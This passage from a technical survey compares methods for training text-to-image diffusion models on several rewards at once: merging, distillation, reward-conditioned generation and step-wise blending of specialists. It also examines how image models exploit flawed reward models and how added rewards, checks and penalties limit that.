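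The joint DiffusionNFT run may also be a weak baseline. It raised PickScore by 0.25, whereas Zhang and colleagues' joint run of the same algorithm raised it by 0.77 from nearly the same starting score.

#### Merging and distilling the same specialists

*FlowMap-OPD* (Li, Wan and Zhu, 2026) compared averaging, joint training and distillation on the same three rewards. Its base model is a version of FLUX.1-lite-8B that makes an image in a few large steps. The single-reward teachers raised GenEval from 0.504 to 0.845, OCR from 0.349 to 0.850 and PickScore from 20.98 to 23.08. The table shows how much of these gains each combined model kept.

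| Method | GenEval | OCR | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the specialists' LoRAs | 70% | 61% | 54% |
| Sum of the LoRAs | 39% | 54% | 24% |
| TIES | 94% | 60% | 48% |
| Joint training, FlowMap-GRPO | 67% | 89% | 92% |
| Joint training, MeanFlowNFT | 38% | 73% | 34% |
| Distillation, FlowMap-OPD | 104% | 107% | 103% |

The TIES merging method drops the smallest parameter changes. Where specialists push a parameter in opposite directions, it keeps only the changes in the stronger direction. TIES greatly improved the GenEval score but did not improve the other two rewards. Adding the LoRAs at full strength was worse than averaging them. It cut the image-quality score DeQA from 4.17 to 2.58, probably because the combined change moved the model too far from its starting point.

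Distillation beat each specialist on that specialist's own reward after 300 updates, not counting the teachers' training. But the joint FlowMap-GRPO run kept far more of the OCR and PickScore gains than any of the merges, so merging specialists is not always better than joint training. Li, Wan and Zhu tested only single merges. Repeated merging might have done better, since it roughly doubled the retained GenEval gain in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

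Fang and colleagues combine the two approaches in Flow-OPD, which can start the student from a merge of the teachers and then distil. An extra teacher with no particular task supervises every prompt to preserve general image quality. The student scored 0.92 on GenEval and 0.94 on OCR, compared with 0.73 and 0.83 when the same team trained on all four rewards together. The student kept 94 per cent of the GenEval specialist's gain.

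#### Can a student beat its teachers?

Several students have slightly outperformed their teachers, whereas a perfect copy would only equal them. *Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion* (2026) distilled four specialists, for CLIP, GenEval, OCR and PickScore, into a student that makes an image in four network evaluations. This student scored higher on OCR than one trained only by the OCR teacher, though single-teacher students did better on several other rewards. The four-teacher student also beat the original 28-evaluation model on all six metrics, including HPS and ImageReward, which had no teacher.

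*DexOPD* (2026) aims to train a student that outperforms its teachers. Earlier methods had already extrapolated from a teacher to create a stronger target, and *DexOPD* extrapolates from the student as well. It generates several candidates from the same starting noise and uses the rewards to decide which differences between them to reinforce. Its student, based on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, scored 0.974 on GenEval, 0.952 on OCR and 6.49 on an aesthetic score, higher than the specialist on each. Because this last stage uses the rewards, the method is partly a return to joint training.

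### Use in larger image models

Developers of larger image models also train specialists and then distil them. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Swift-Image, a 6-billion-parameter model that generates and edits images. After ordinary training, the team used reinforcement learning to train one specialist for generation, one for general editing and several for kinds of editing that joint training had improved too little. The team then distilled the specialists into a student that started from a model already trained on all the tasks together. During distillation, they sent each prompt to the specialist for its task.

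Across five editing tests, the average score rose from 3.98 to 4.16 out of 5 after both reinforcement learning and distillation. Hu and colleagues don't give scores for the jointly trained model before distillation, so the improvement can't be credited to the specialists alone.

Distillation also produced a smaller model with 3 billion parameters, which learned from the 6-billion-parameter specialists. Averaging can't change the model's size, because it requires models with the same architecture and a common starting point.

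*Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar design with two teachers. One was trained on rewards for aesthetics, fidelity to the prompt and portraits, and the other on rewards for following editing instructions and preserving faces. The researchers judged the distilled model's pictures better than those of a jointly trained model, but their comparison consists of example images, so it doesn't measure the size of the difference.

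In both systems, distillation separates tasks more than it separates rewards. The Qwen generation teacher was still trained on three rewards that had to be balanced, and Li, Yu and colleagues' third teacher was trained on a mix of three. When rewards that apply to the same picture conflict, the developer therefore still has to set their weights while training the teacher.

Another weakness of separating prompts by task is that what a student learns on one kind of prompt can spread to others. *StepX-OPD* (2026) shows fourteen prompts on which the DiffusionOPD student wrote a word from the prompt into the picture. Its tests include prompts that call for no text. The researchers picked these examples because the fault occurred, so the examples don't show how common it is. GenEval and PickScore don't specifically check for such lettering, and an OCR test uses only prompts that ask for text, so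 a model could make this mistake often and still score well on all three.

Separate specialists aren't always necessary either. Zhang and colleagues' Self-OPD, which uses no teachers, beat Flow-OPD 0.952 to 0.859 on a strict version of GenEval and 0.960 to 0.939 on OCR. It also had a slightly higher PickScore on general prompts, though DiffusionOPD's was higher still.

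## Can the trade-off be chosen when an image is generated?

Even with distillation, the developer fixes one balance between rewards that apply to the same picture, but users want different balances. One user needs a poster with perfect spelling, while another would accept a misspelt sign in a more beautiful picture. A model that offers many points on the Pareto front can serve both.

Letting users choose the trade-off is valuable even if the Pareto front doesn't improve. Suppose a model can score 0.9 on legibility and 0.3 on beauty, 0.6 on both, or 0.3 on legibility and 0.9 on beauty. A developer who has to pick one setting for everybody might pick the middle one. If half the users care only about legibility and the other half only about beauty, letting them choose raises the score each user cares about from 0.6 to 0.9.

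Averaging the weights of specialist models allows some choice of trade-off, but each balance requires its own merged model. Other methods let the user set the balance for each image through the prompt, through an extra input to the model, or by combining several models during generation.

### A word that imitates a specialist

A text encoder turns each word of a prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. A developer can add a made-up word and let training set its embedding to any value. Chen and colleagues' reward-aware token embeddings (RaTE) add one such word, or token, for each reward. The idea comes from Textual Inversion, which learns a word for a particular object from three to five photographs.

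To train a token, the method first has the specialist make an image $z_0$ from a prompt $p$. It mixes the image with fresh noise $\epsilon$ to get $z_t = (1-\sigma_t)z_0 + \sigma_t\epsilon$. The frozen base model $v$ then receives the noisy image and the prompt with the token added, and training adjusts only the token's embedding $e_i$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert v(z_t, t, c(p, e_i)) - (\epsilon - z_0)\rVert^2\,\right].$$

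This is the ordinary flow-matching loss, with the specialist's image in place of a real one. The table shows results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The figures in brackets are the share of the specialist's gain that each token keeps on its own reward.

| Tokens added to the prompt | GenEval | PickScore | OCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 21.784 | 0.601 |
| GenEval | 0.76 (32%) | 21.732 | 0.601 |
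| PickScore | 0.69 | 22.052 (17%) | 0.591 |
| OCR | 0.68 | 21.724 | 0.623 (7%) |
| GenEval, then PickScore, then OCR | 0.76 | 21.992 | 0.613 |

A single token recovers at most a third of the specialist's gain and can lower the scores for other rewards. The PickScore token lowered OCR from 0.601 to 0.591, and the other two tokens each lowered PickScore by 0.05 or 0.06. These losses are small enough to be due to chance, but so is the OCR token's 0.022 gain in OCR.

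The tokens also lose some of the specialists' useful side effects. The PickScore specialist raised OCR by 0.115, but the PickScore token didn't raise it. This is probably because a token can only prompt the frozen model to draw things it can already draw, and can't improve its spelling.

Chen and colleagues report that when several tokens follow the prompt, the first one accounts for most of the gain, but the effect is slight in their scores. With the GenEval and PickScore tokens together, GenEval reached 0.77 when its token came first and 0.74 when it came second, a difference that could be due to chance. All six orders of the three tokens beat the base model on all three rewards.

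Repeating a token doesn't increase the strength of its preference. Ten copies of the PickScore token produced a score of 21.993, slightly lower than one copy did. A user can therefore switch a preference on or off, but can't choose a level in between.

The tokens also improved the model that Chen and colleagues had already merged with MapReduce LoRA:

| Model | GenEval | PickScore | OCR | VILA | VQAScore |
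|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged model | 0.90 | 22.552 | 0.923 | 6.266 | 0.885 |
| Merged model with tokens | 0.92 | 22.777 | 0.936 | 7.238 | 0.877 |

The share of the PickScore gain that was retained rose from 49 to 63 per cent, and the VILA score rose above even the PickScore specialist's 6.755. But the method chooses a token to suit the preference, so the scores for the three rewards may come from different settings.

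Training the tokens took about 16 per cent as much compute as MapReduce LoRA. This figure probably excludes training the specialists, which took about half as many steps as the whole merging method, but a developer who merges specialists already has them. When an image is generated, the only extra computation comes from a slightly longer prompt.

The tokens were much less stable on FLUX.1-dev. Chen and colleagues say this is because the model processes text and image together, so changing a token disturbs both, whereas Stable Diffusion keeps them more separate. That can't be the whole reason, because Stable Diffusion 3.5 also processes text and image tokens in joint blocks, as Golan and colleagues describe.

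### One model trained on many weightings

ParetoSlider, from Golan and colleagues, makes the reward weights an input to the model. With two rewards, the input might be $\omega = (0.7, 0.3)$. During training, the method draws random weights for each prompt, with extra draws at the extremes, where only one reward counts. It generates a group of images with those weights as input and uses the same weights to score them for the update. A small added network passes the weights to the image model's layers. After training, the user can use a slider to choose any balance between the rewards.

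The updates build on DiffusionNFT, the algorithm that trains on finished images with noise added. For each reward $m$, the method normalises the scores within the group to get an advantage $A_m$, then converts it to a number between 0 and 1:

$$\rho_m = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\operatorname{clip}(A_m/5,\,-1,\,1) .$$

The loss for that reward is

$$\mathcal{L}_m = \rho_m\lVert v_+ - v\rVert^2 + (1-\rho_m)\lVert v_- - v\rVert^2 ,$$

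where $v$ is the direction from the generated image to the noise. The prediction $v_+$ changes in the same direction as the model's own prediction, and $v_-$ in the opposite direction. A high $\rho_m$ therefore draws the model towards the image and a low one drives it away. The total loss is $\sum_m \omega_m \mathcal{L}_m$.

Golan and colleagues call this "late scalarization", because the rewards stay separate until the losses are added. In practice it amounts to the separate normalisation that Multi-GRPO and *GDPO* use. The predictions $v_+$ and $v_-$ are the same for every reward, so the total depends only on $\sum_m \omega_m\rho_m$. In a group of 24 images, no normalised advantage can exceed $\sqrt{23}$, or about 4.8, so the clipping never takes effect, and

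$$\sum_m \omega_m\rho_m = \tfrac12 + \tfrac1{10}\sum_m \omega_m A_m .$$

The important difference from those methods is that the model can see the weights.

#### Comparison with fixed weights

The main image test trades photorealism against a hand-drawn look in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Golan and colleagues compared ParetoSlider with five DiffusionNFT models, each trained on a different fixed weighted sum of the rewards. Each model trained for nine epochs, as ParetoSlider did, so the five together had about five times as much training. A second test, on the image editor FLUX Kontext, trades following the instruction against preserving the original picture. Both tests used 100 prompts. The editing test's metric was not used in training. The main test measured photorealism by CLIP score, which was not a reward in the main training runs. But ParetoSlider and the fixed-weight models all started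 from a checkpoint that Golan and colleagues had already trained on CLIP score and PickScore.

| Task | Method | Settings tested | Settings not dominated | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo or sketch | ParetoSlider | 5 | 5 | 0.870 |
| | Rewriting the prompt | 3 | 2 | 0.827 |
| | Flow-Multi | 1 | 1 | 0.683 |
| | Five fixed-weight models | 5 | 2 | 0.435 |
| Editing | ParetoSlider | 5 | 5 | 0.574 |
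| | Changing the strength of text guidance | 4 | 3 | 0.561 |
| | Five fixed-weight models | 5 | 4 | 0.516 |
| | Rewriting the instruction | 3 | 3 | 0.459 |

One adjustable model beat five fixed-weight models on both tasks, by a wide margin on the first. But the fixed-weight models were a weak baseline on the first task. Flow-Multi, which selects images by dominance and produces one model with a single balance, covered more of the space than all five together. Golan and colleagues observe that the fixed-weight models tended to collapse towards the dominant reward.

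Unequal spread between the rewards could explain that collapse, since the fixed-weight models did not normalise each reward separately. But when Golan and colleagues combined the rewards earlier in ParetoSlider, the model still covered a similar front, though with less evenly spaced intermediate settings. Training on many weightings may therefore itself have helped. A model that starts from photographs and always trains with equal weights may rarely produce a sketch to learn from. ParetoSlider also trains with all the weight on sketches, and can use what it learns there at intermediate settings.

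Prompt rewriting covered almost as much of the trade-off space as ParetoSlider, with no training of the image model. A language model added phrases asking for a photograph, a sketch or a blend of the two. Ordinary words already describe these styles well, but no simple phrase asks for a little less beauty in exchange for better spelling, so that trade-off would be a better test. Neither measured task included GenEval or OCR, and ParetoSlider's effect on the PickScore shortfall in joint training is unknown.

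### Asking for a score instead of a weight

In *MIRO*, Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2026) built the choice into pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. They scored 16 million captioned images with seven reward models: an aesthetic predictor, HPS, ImageReward, PickScore, VQAScore, a version of CLIP, and SciScore, which rates scientific accuracy. For each reward, they sorted the images into bins of equal size. The image generator trained on all the images, each one with its caption and seven bin numbers, so it learned what images with low, middling and high scores look like.

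When generating an image, the user chooses a target for each reward, from 0 for the lowest bin to 1 for the highest. Unlike a weight, which sets how much of one reward the model should give up for another, a target specifies a particular level. If few training images combine the chosen levels, the model has had little opportunity to learn what such an image looks like.

The sampler strengthens the effect by comparing two predictions at each step, one for the wanted scores $s^+$ and one for unwanted scores $s^-$:

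$$\hat v = (1+g)\,v(x_t,c,s^+) - g\,v(x_t,c,s^-) .$$

A larger $g$ moves the image further away from the unwanted scores. Each step takes two network evaluations, the same as ordinary guidance.

| Model | Targets | GenEval | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward input | None | 0.52 | 5.18 | 0.52 |
| Aesthetic score as the only input | Highest | 0.33 | 6.65 | 0.00 |
| Seven rewards | All highest | 0.57 | 6.28 | 1.06 |
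| Seven rewards, improved captions | All highest | 0.68 | 6.28 | 1.11 |
| Seven rewards, improved captions | Aesthetic score at 0.625, others highest | 0.75 | 5.24 | 1.18 |

The last two rows describe the same trained model. A language model that can read images wrote half of its training captions. Lowering the aesthetic target to 0.625 raised GenEval from 0.68 to 0.75 and cut the aesthetic score by about one point. Lowering the target further reduced both scores.

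Leaving the aesthetic reward out of training had a similar effect. In the version with ordinary captions, it raised GenEval from 0.57 to 0.63 and lowered the aesthetic score from 6.28 to 5.05. But removing the reward sets the trade-off for every user, whereas a target lets each user choose it when generating an image.

A developer can add reward inputs to a model that was first trained without them. Dufour and colleagues trained a model without reward inputs for 450,000 steps and added the inputs for the last 50,000. It scored 0.56 on GenEval and 6.22 on aesthetics, almost the same as a model trained with seven rewards throughout, but its ImageReward score was lower, at 0.88.

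Dufour and colleagues compare MIRO only with models that have one reward input or none, so their results do not show whether it beats training on a fixed weighted sum of rewards. Their model is also small, with 0.36 billion parameters, and makes images 256 pixels wide.

### Mixing specialists at every denoising step

A third approach keeps the specialists separate and combines their predictions while the image forms. Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Blend*, give every specialist the same half-finished image at each step. If specialist $i$ would change the image by $f_i$, the combined change is

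$$f_w(x_t,t) = \sum_i w_i\, f_i(x_t,t), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1 .$$

For each image, the user sets the weights $w_i$ for combining the specialists. Averaging the specialists' parameters only approximates this combination. Diffusion Blend calculates it directly, so it still works when fine-tuning has moved the specialists far apart.

#### The approximation behind the rule

Even an exact average of the predictions is only an approximation to the model that training on the combined reward would ideally produce. With a drift penalty of weight $\alpha$, the ideal model for reward $r$ adds a steering term to the base model's prediction. Apart from a scale factor, the term is

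$$u_r(x_t) = \nabla_{x_t}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r(x_0)/\alpha}\,\middle|\,x_t\right],$$

where the average covers all the finished images $x_0$ that the base model might make from $x_t$. If the logarithm and the exponential cancelled out, the term would be $\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r(x_0)\mid x_t]/\alpha$. Doubling a reward would then double its term, and the term for a weighted sum of rewards would be the weighted sum of their terms. But they do not cancel when the possible images have different scores.

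Suppose a half-finished image can turn into only two pictures, A with a 20 per cent chance and B with an 80 per cent chance. Picture A scores 1 on the first reward and 0 on the second, and B scores 0 and 1. With equal weights both pictures are worth 0.5, so the ideal model steers towards neither. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the first specialist steers towards A with a strength of 5.0, while the second steers towards B with a strength of 1.25 in the same units. The blend therefore steers towards A with a strength of about 1.9, all of which is error. With $\alpha = 1$ the two strengths are 1.28 and 0.72, and the error drops to about 0.3.

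Cheng and colleagues derive an upper limit on the error that follows the same pattern. This limit grows when the possible finished images vary widely in score and when $\alpha$ is very small, so the blend becomes less reliable as the drift penalty in the specialists' training gets weaker. They warn that the method might fail if developers reduce $\alpha$ dramatically.

#### Results and time per image

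Cheng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 25 prompts about coloured objects and tested it on 1,000 similar ones. They used ImageReward and VILA as reward models and rescaled VILA's scores to run from −2 to 2. The table shows the results for equal weights.

| Method | ImageReward | VILA | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.22 | −0.14 | 5.46 |
| Model retrained for these weights | 0.34 | 0.14 | 5.46 |
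| Diffusion Blend | 0.27 | 0.21 | 11.11 |
| Diffusion Blend, one specialist per step | 0.31 | 0.14 | 5.64 |
| Averaged parameters | −0.12 | −0.04 | 5.46 |
| Guidance by reward gradients | −0.08 | 0.14 | 121.58 |
| Search among candidates | 0.30 | −0.04 | 185.26 |

Diffusion Blend and the retrained model had the same average score, 0.24. At other weights, retraining did better. When ImageReward had a weight of 0.2, both models scored 0.38 on VILA, but the retrained model scored 0.24 on ImageReward and Diffusion Blend scored 0.05.

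Blending's lead over merging, which averages the specialists' parameters, may be unusually large in this experiment. The merged model scored well below the average of the two specialists, which was 0.11 on ImageReward and 0.15 on VILA. Chen and colleagues' merged models roughly matched their specialists' average, so blending would have less room to improve on them.

Running two specialists doubles the time per image, and each additional one would add the same amount again. The faster version picks one specialist at random for each step, with probabilities equal to the weights. The random choices average out over many small steps, and Cheng and colleagues prove that the distribution of images is the same as with full blending if the steps are infinitely small. With ordinary steps, the scores were close to those from full blending, and each image took only 3 per cent longer than with the base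 model.

They also blended two, three and four specialists with equal weights. The gain in VILA score over the base model fell from 0.38 to 0.29 and then 0.22 as VILA's share of the blend shrank. Averaging the specialists' parameters instead raised the score by only 0.13, 0.08 and 0.05. Another test paired VILA with a reward for images that compress into small files, which favours smooth pictures with little detail. Blending again achieved a better weighted score than averaging, even though the two rewards conflict.

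The same approach can adjust how strongly a single reward affects the image. The combined step is $(1-\lambda)f_{\text{pre}} + \lambda f_r$, where $f_{\text{pre}}$ is the base model and $f_r$ is the specialist. Setting $\lambda$ below 1 weakens the specialist's influence, and setting it above 1 exaggerates it. In tests with ImageReward, the average scores closely followed those of models retrained with different drift penalties. A user who finds a specialist's style overdone could therefore lower $\lambda$ instead of retraining the model.

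#### Can the approximation be avoided?

Step-level denoising-time alignment reaches a similar rule by changing the problem. It treats each denoising step as a separate decision with its own reward $q_i$, instead of scoring only the finished image. With a drift penalty of weight $\beta$, the best next step for specialist $i$ has the distribution $p_i \propto p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{q_i/\beta}$. For weights that add up to 1, the best distribution for the combined reward is then exactly

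$$p_w \propto p_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\sum_i w_i q_i/\beta} = \prod_i p_i^{\,w_i} .$$

If the specialists' steps are Gaussians with the same spread, $p_w$ is also a Gaussian, and its centre is the weighted average of theirs. The blending rule is exact for this problem, but the step rewards are approximate instead, because a reward model scores only the finished image and the value of a half-finished one depends on which model completes it. Every specialist still has to run at every step.

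The two slowest methods in the table need no specialists, because they use the reward models during generation. One follows the rewards' gradients, and the other generates 20 candidates at a time and keeps the most promising. Sample Reward Soups belongs to this family. At each step, it uses scored samples to estimate a search direction for each reward, then mixes the directions according to the user's weights. Early on, the searches for different rewards are still close together, so they can share scored samples, which reduces calls to the reward models. Generating each image still takes far more computation than it would with a model that learned the rewards in training.

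### Moving along the front or beyond it

The methods that change the model do most of their computation during training, while those that combine specialist models or run reward models can add computation for every image.

| Method | What the developer trains | Extra work per image | Rewards in measured tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaTE | A specialist and a token for each reward | A slightly longer prompt | 3 |
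| ParetoSlider | One model with weights as input | Almost none | 2 |
| MIRO | One model with target scores as input | None beyond ordinary guidance | 7 |
| Diffusion Blend | A specialist for each reward | One network evaluation per step for each additional specialist | 2 to 4 |
| Diffusion Blend, one specialist per step | A specialist for each reward | About 3 per cent more time | 2 to 4 |

Specialists make it easier to add a reward later. With Diffusion Blend, the developer trains one more specialist and leaves the others alone. With ParetoSlider or MIRO, the developer would have to train the whole model further to teach it a new input. For a service that generates millions of images, though, that training may cost less than running several specialists for every picture.

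Changing a weight or a target usually moves the model along its Pareto front. When MIRO's aesthetic target was changed, for example, a better GenEval score came with less attractive images. Diffusion Blend also mostly offers intermediate balances, and models retrained for a particular balance did as well or better on the weighted reward. Its advantage over retraining is that two specialist models can replace a separate model for every balance.

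A method moves the front outward when it produces a model that dominates earlier ones. MIRO did this in training, since its model with seven reward inputs beat the one with none on GenEval, aesthetics and ImageReward. Adding tokens to Chen and colleagues' merged model may have done so too, if one setting produces all three higher scores. ParetoSlider's front lay beyond that of the fixed-weight models, but stronger fixed-weight training might close some of the gap.

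Extra computation at generation can also improve the trade-off. Dufour and colleagues generated 128 images per prompt with every reward target set to its highest value and kept the one with the best ImageReward. GenEval reached 0.75, the same as with the lower aesthetic target, while the aesthetic score stayed at 6.28 instead of falling to 5.24. This method takes 128 times as much computation for each picture.

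## Do higher scores on several rewards mean better images?

Two scores can conflict because people want two things that are hard to combine. Ornate lettering, for example, may make a poster more beautiful but harder to read, whichever reward models score it. Scores can also conflict because a reward model is wrong. CLIP tends to give richly detailed images low scores, so a detailed background can make people like a picture more while lowering its CLIP score, and that drop does no harm.

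A falling score can also be a sign of reward hacking, as when training raises a preference score by making colours garish while an object detector finds fewer of the requested objects. In all three cases one score rises and another falls, so telling them apart requires looking at the images.

### What four reward settings did to Janus-Pro

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* examines both the scores and the images. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) trained Janus-Pro, a model that can interpret images as well as generate them, for about 3,000 steps. The reward was either HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, both of these together, or ORM, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

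Training on HPS first produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours, then over-saturated, unrealistic pictures in which the requested objects were less accurate. Scores in the HPS run began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on the detector or on ORM instead made the scenes simpler and centred them on the requested objects, with less variety and realism. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains across the metrics, but the colours were still over-saturated.

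All four settings also produced structural faults, which the researchers call artifacts, such as impossibly bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body with a bear's head. To see why no reward prevented these faults, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but human judges had found artifacts in only one.

| Reward | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Faulty image scored higher | Accuracy, with ties as half |
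|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so HPS and DeQA did no better than guessing. The aesthetic predictor and MANIQA did worse than guessing, so training on them could encourage artifacts.

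The detector and ORM have a different weakness in that they gave most pairs equal scores. When their scores differed, the detector was right 78 per cent of the time and ORM 74 per cent. Under GRPO, a tie favours neither image, whereas HPS scored the faulty image higher in almost half the pairs.

### A reward for realism creates its own trade-off

The last row of the table is the researchers' own reward. ArtifactReward asks an existing model that can read images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts, and uses the probabilities of the two answers:

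$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}} .$$

The researchers improved the wording of the question rather than retraining the model. They used an automatic procedure that collects wrong answers, explains what went wrong, rewrites the question and keeps the best versions. This took only about 200 labelled images. The paper doesn't mention a separate set of test pairs, so the 80 per cent figure may be a little high.

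They then added ArtifactReward to each training setting and tested the models on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some general knowledge. For example, the prompt "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o scored the images for consistency with the prompt, realism and beauty. The table shows results for the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro.

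| Rewards in training | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Aesthetic, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetic, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Detector | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| HPS and detector | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
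| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| HPS, detector and ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.577 | 0.521 | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

On the small model, every reward raised all three scores, even though the images contained the faults described above. The 7-billion-parameter model started with higher scores, which left more room for them to fall. HPS training lowered its consistency and realism scores, and detector training lowered its realism and beauty scores.

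Adding ArtifactReward to HPS training on the small model raised realism from 0.452 to 0.576 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.612 to 0.547. The researchers expected this because the new reward discourages exaggerated colour. Part of the drop is harmless if GPT-4o overrates the beauty of saturated images, but if people do like the stronger colours, beauty and realism conflict. The study can't show which is true because AI judges scored all the trained models.

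WISE's overall score gives consistency 70 per cent of the weight, realism 20 and beauty 10, which hides the trade-off. When the researchers trained the larger model with ArtifactReward as well as HPS and the detector, its overall score rose from 0.516 to 0.523. With equal weights, the score would have fallen from 0.574 to 0.571.

### Are several rewards a safeguard?

The case for using several rewards is that they have different flaws. Garish colour alone can raise an image's HPS score but not its detector score, while clear but dull objects raise the detector score and add little to HPS. The results on the larger Janus-Pro support this, since training on HPS and the detector together beat training on either alone on all three WISE scores. Ba and colleagues make a similar argument for their joint domination rate, which counts an image as a success only if it improves on every reward.

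The case against is that rewards can share mistakes. Suppose reward $k$ gives an image the score

$$r_k = q + b + e_k ,$$

where $q$ is the image's true quality, $b$ is an error that all the rewards share and $e_k$ is an independent error of that reward alone. Averaging $K$ rewards leaves an error with variance

$$\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{K} .$$

If $\sigma_b^2 = 0.5$ and $\sigma_e^2 = 1$, one reward has an error variance of 1.5 and the average of four has 0.75, but no number of rewards brings it below 0.5. Training makes the shared error worse, because it makes high-scoring images more likely, including those that all the rewards score too highly. Structural faults seem to reflect a shared error, since they persisted when the UCLA researchers combined HPS with the detector.

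Training on a weak reward can also make results worse overall. When Ba and colleagues removed two weak rewards from training, about twice as many images improved on all four rewards at once.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* gives evidence for both sides. Its authors work at UCLA and at Arena, which runs a website where people vote between images without knowing which models made them. They trained FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter model, on several sets of rewards. The preference reward was either PickScore or Arena-RM, which they trained on about 5 million votes from the website. An AI judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then compared each trained model with the original on 1,000 prompts from real users.

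| Rewards in training | Win rate with Arena-RM (%) | Win rate with PickScore (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference alone | 50.7 | 46.1 |
| Preference and a faithfulness checklist | 58.9 | 57.7 |
| Preference, faithfulness and a constraint checklist | 64.2 | 58.1 |

With the faithfulness checklist as its sole reward, the model won only 36.6 per cent of comparisons. The images clearly improved only when the model was trained on both kinds of reward together.

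The combination also led the model to add unrequested objects, because these can make a faithfulness checklist easier to satisfy. One prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, but the model also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The constraint checklist penalises such additions. When the researchers applied it to every prompt, the model also left out harmless background detail, so they limited it to prompts that call for strict adherence.

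A published recipe that used more rewards did much worse. It uses DiffusionNFT to train on PickScore, HPS and CLIP throughout, and adds GenEval in one stage and OCR in another. The trained model won 29.0 per cent of comparisons with the original FLUX.2-dev, and 39.6 per cent when GPT-5.4 was the judge. PickScore, HPS and the CLIP score all build on CLIP, so they may share many errors. The recipe also differed in its schedule and in how it combined scores, so the choice of rewards may not be the only cause of the worse results.

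### Using a reward as a check instead of a target

An extra reward doesn't have to be something the model tries to maximise. The Arena researchers examined 205 failures of their best model and found two common faults: garbled text that nobody had asked for, and photographic images where the prompt asked for another style. They built a detector for each fault and used it as a veto. If $z$ is an image's normalised preference score and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, the score becomes

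$$\bar z = z - v\max(z, 0) .$$

If an image has garbled text, a preference score of 1.5 drops to 0, but a score of −0.5 stays the same. An image without the fault earns no bonus, so training doesn't push the model to optimise for the detector. When the researchers added the detectors' outputs as an ordinary reward instead, the win rate dropped from 63.5 to 52.6 per cent with Arena-RM and from 57.1 to 41.9 per cent with PickScore.

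The model trained without the veto had a slightly higher overall win rate than the one trained with it. But the two models failed on largely different prompts, and merging their LoRAs equally gave a win rate of 66.0 per cent with Arena-RM and 62.6 per cent with PickScore.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use extra rewards to decide which images need a drift penalty. The usual penalty applies to every image and slows learning, although only images with misleading scores need it. Their method trains on a single reward and compares it with two others, an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. For each reward, it calculates the share of the batch that an image beats, written $w$. The measure of suspicion is

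$$U = w_{\text{trained}} - \tfrac12\left(w_{\text{aesthetic}} + w_{\text{ImageReward}}\right) .$$

If an image beats 95 per cent of the batch on OCR but only 20 per cent on the aesthetic score and 30 per cent on ImageReward, then $U = 0.70$. At the start of training, the method penalises only the 10 per cent of images with the highest $U$, and it later adjusts that share. It replaces the reference model at least every 100 steps so that the penalty doesn't keep the model close to its starting point. To preserve variety, it gives more weight to good images that differ from others made from the same prompt.

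The next table shows results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The trained score is OCR in the first group and GenEval in the second. "Ordinary penalty" means GRPO with a weight of 0.01 on drift and no division by the standard deviation.

| Training | Trained score | Aesthetic score | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | OCR 0.58, GenEval 0.63 | 5.07 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
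| **OCR, 600 steps** | | | | | |
| No penalty | 0.93 | 4.67 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Ordinary penalty | 0.86 | 5.08 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 5.07 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| **GenEval, 2,000 steps** | | | | | |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 4.80 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| Ordinary penalty | 0.81 | 5.15 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 5.09 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

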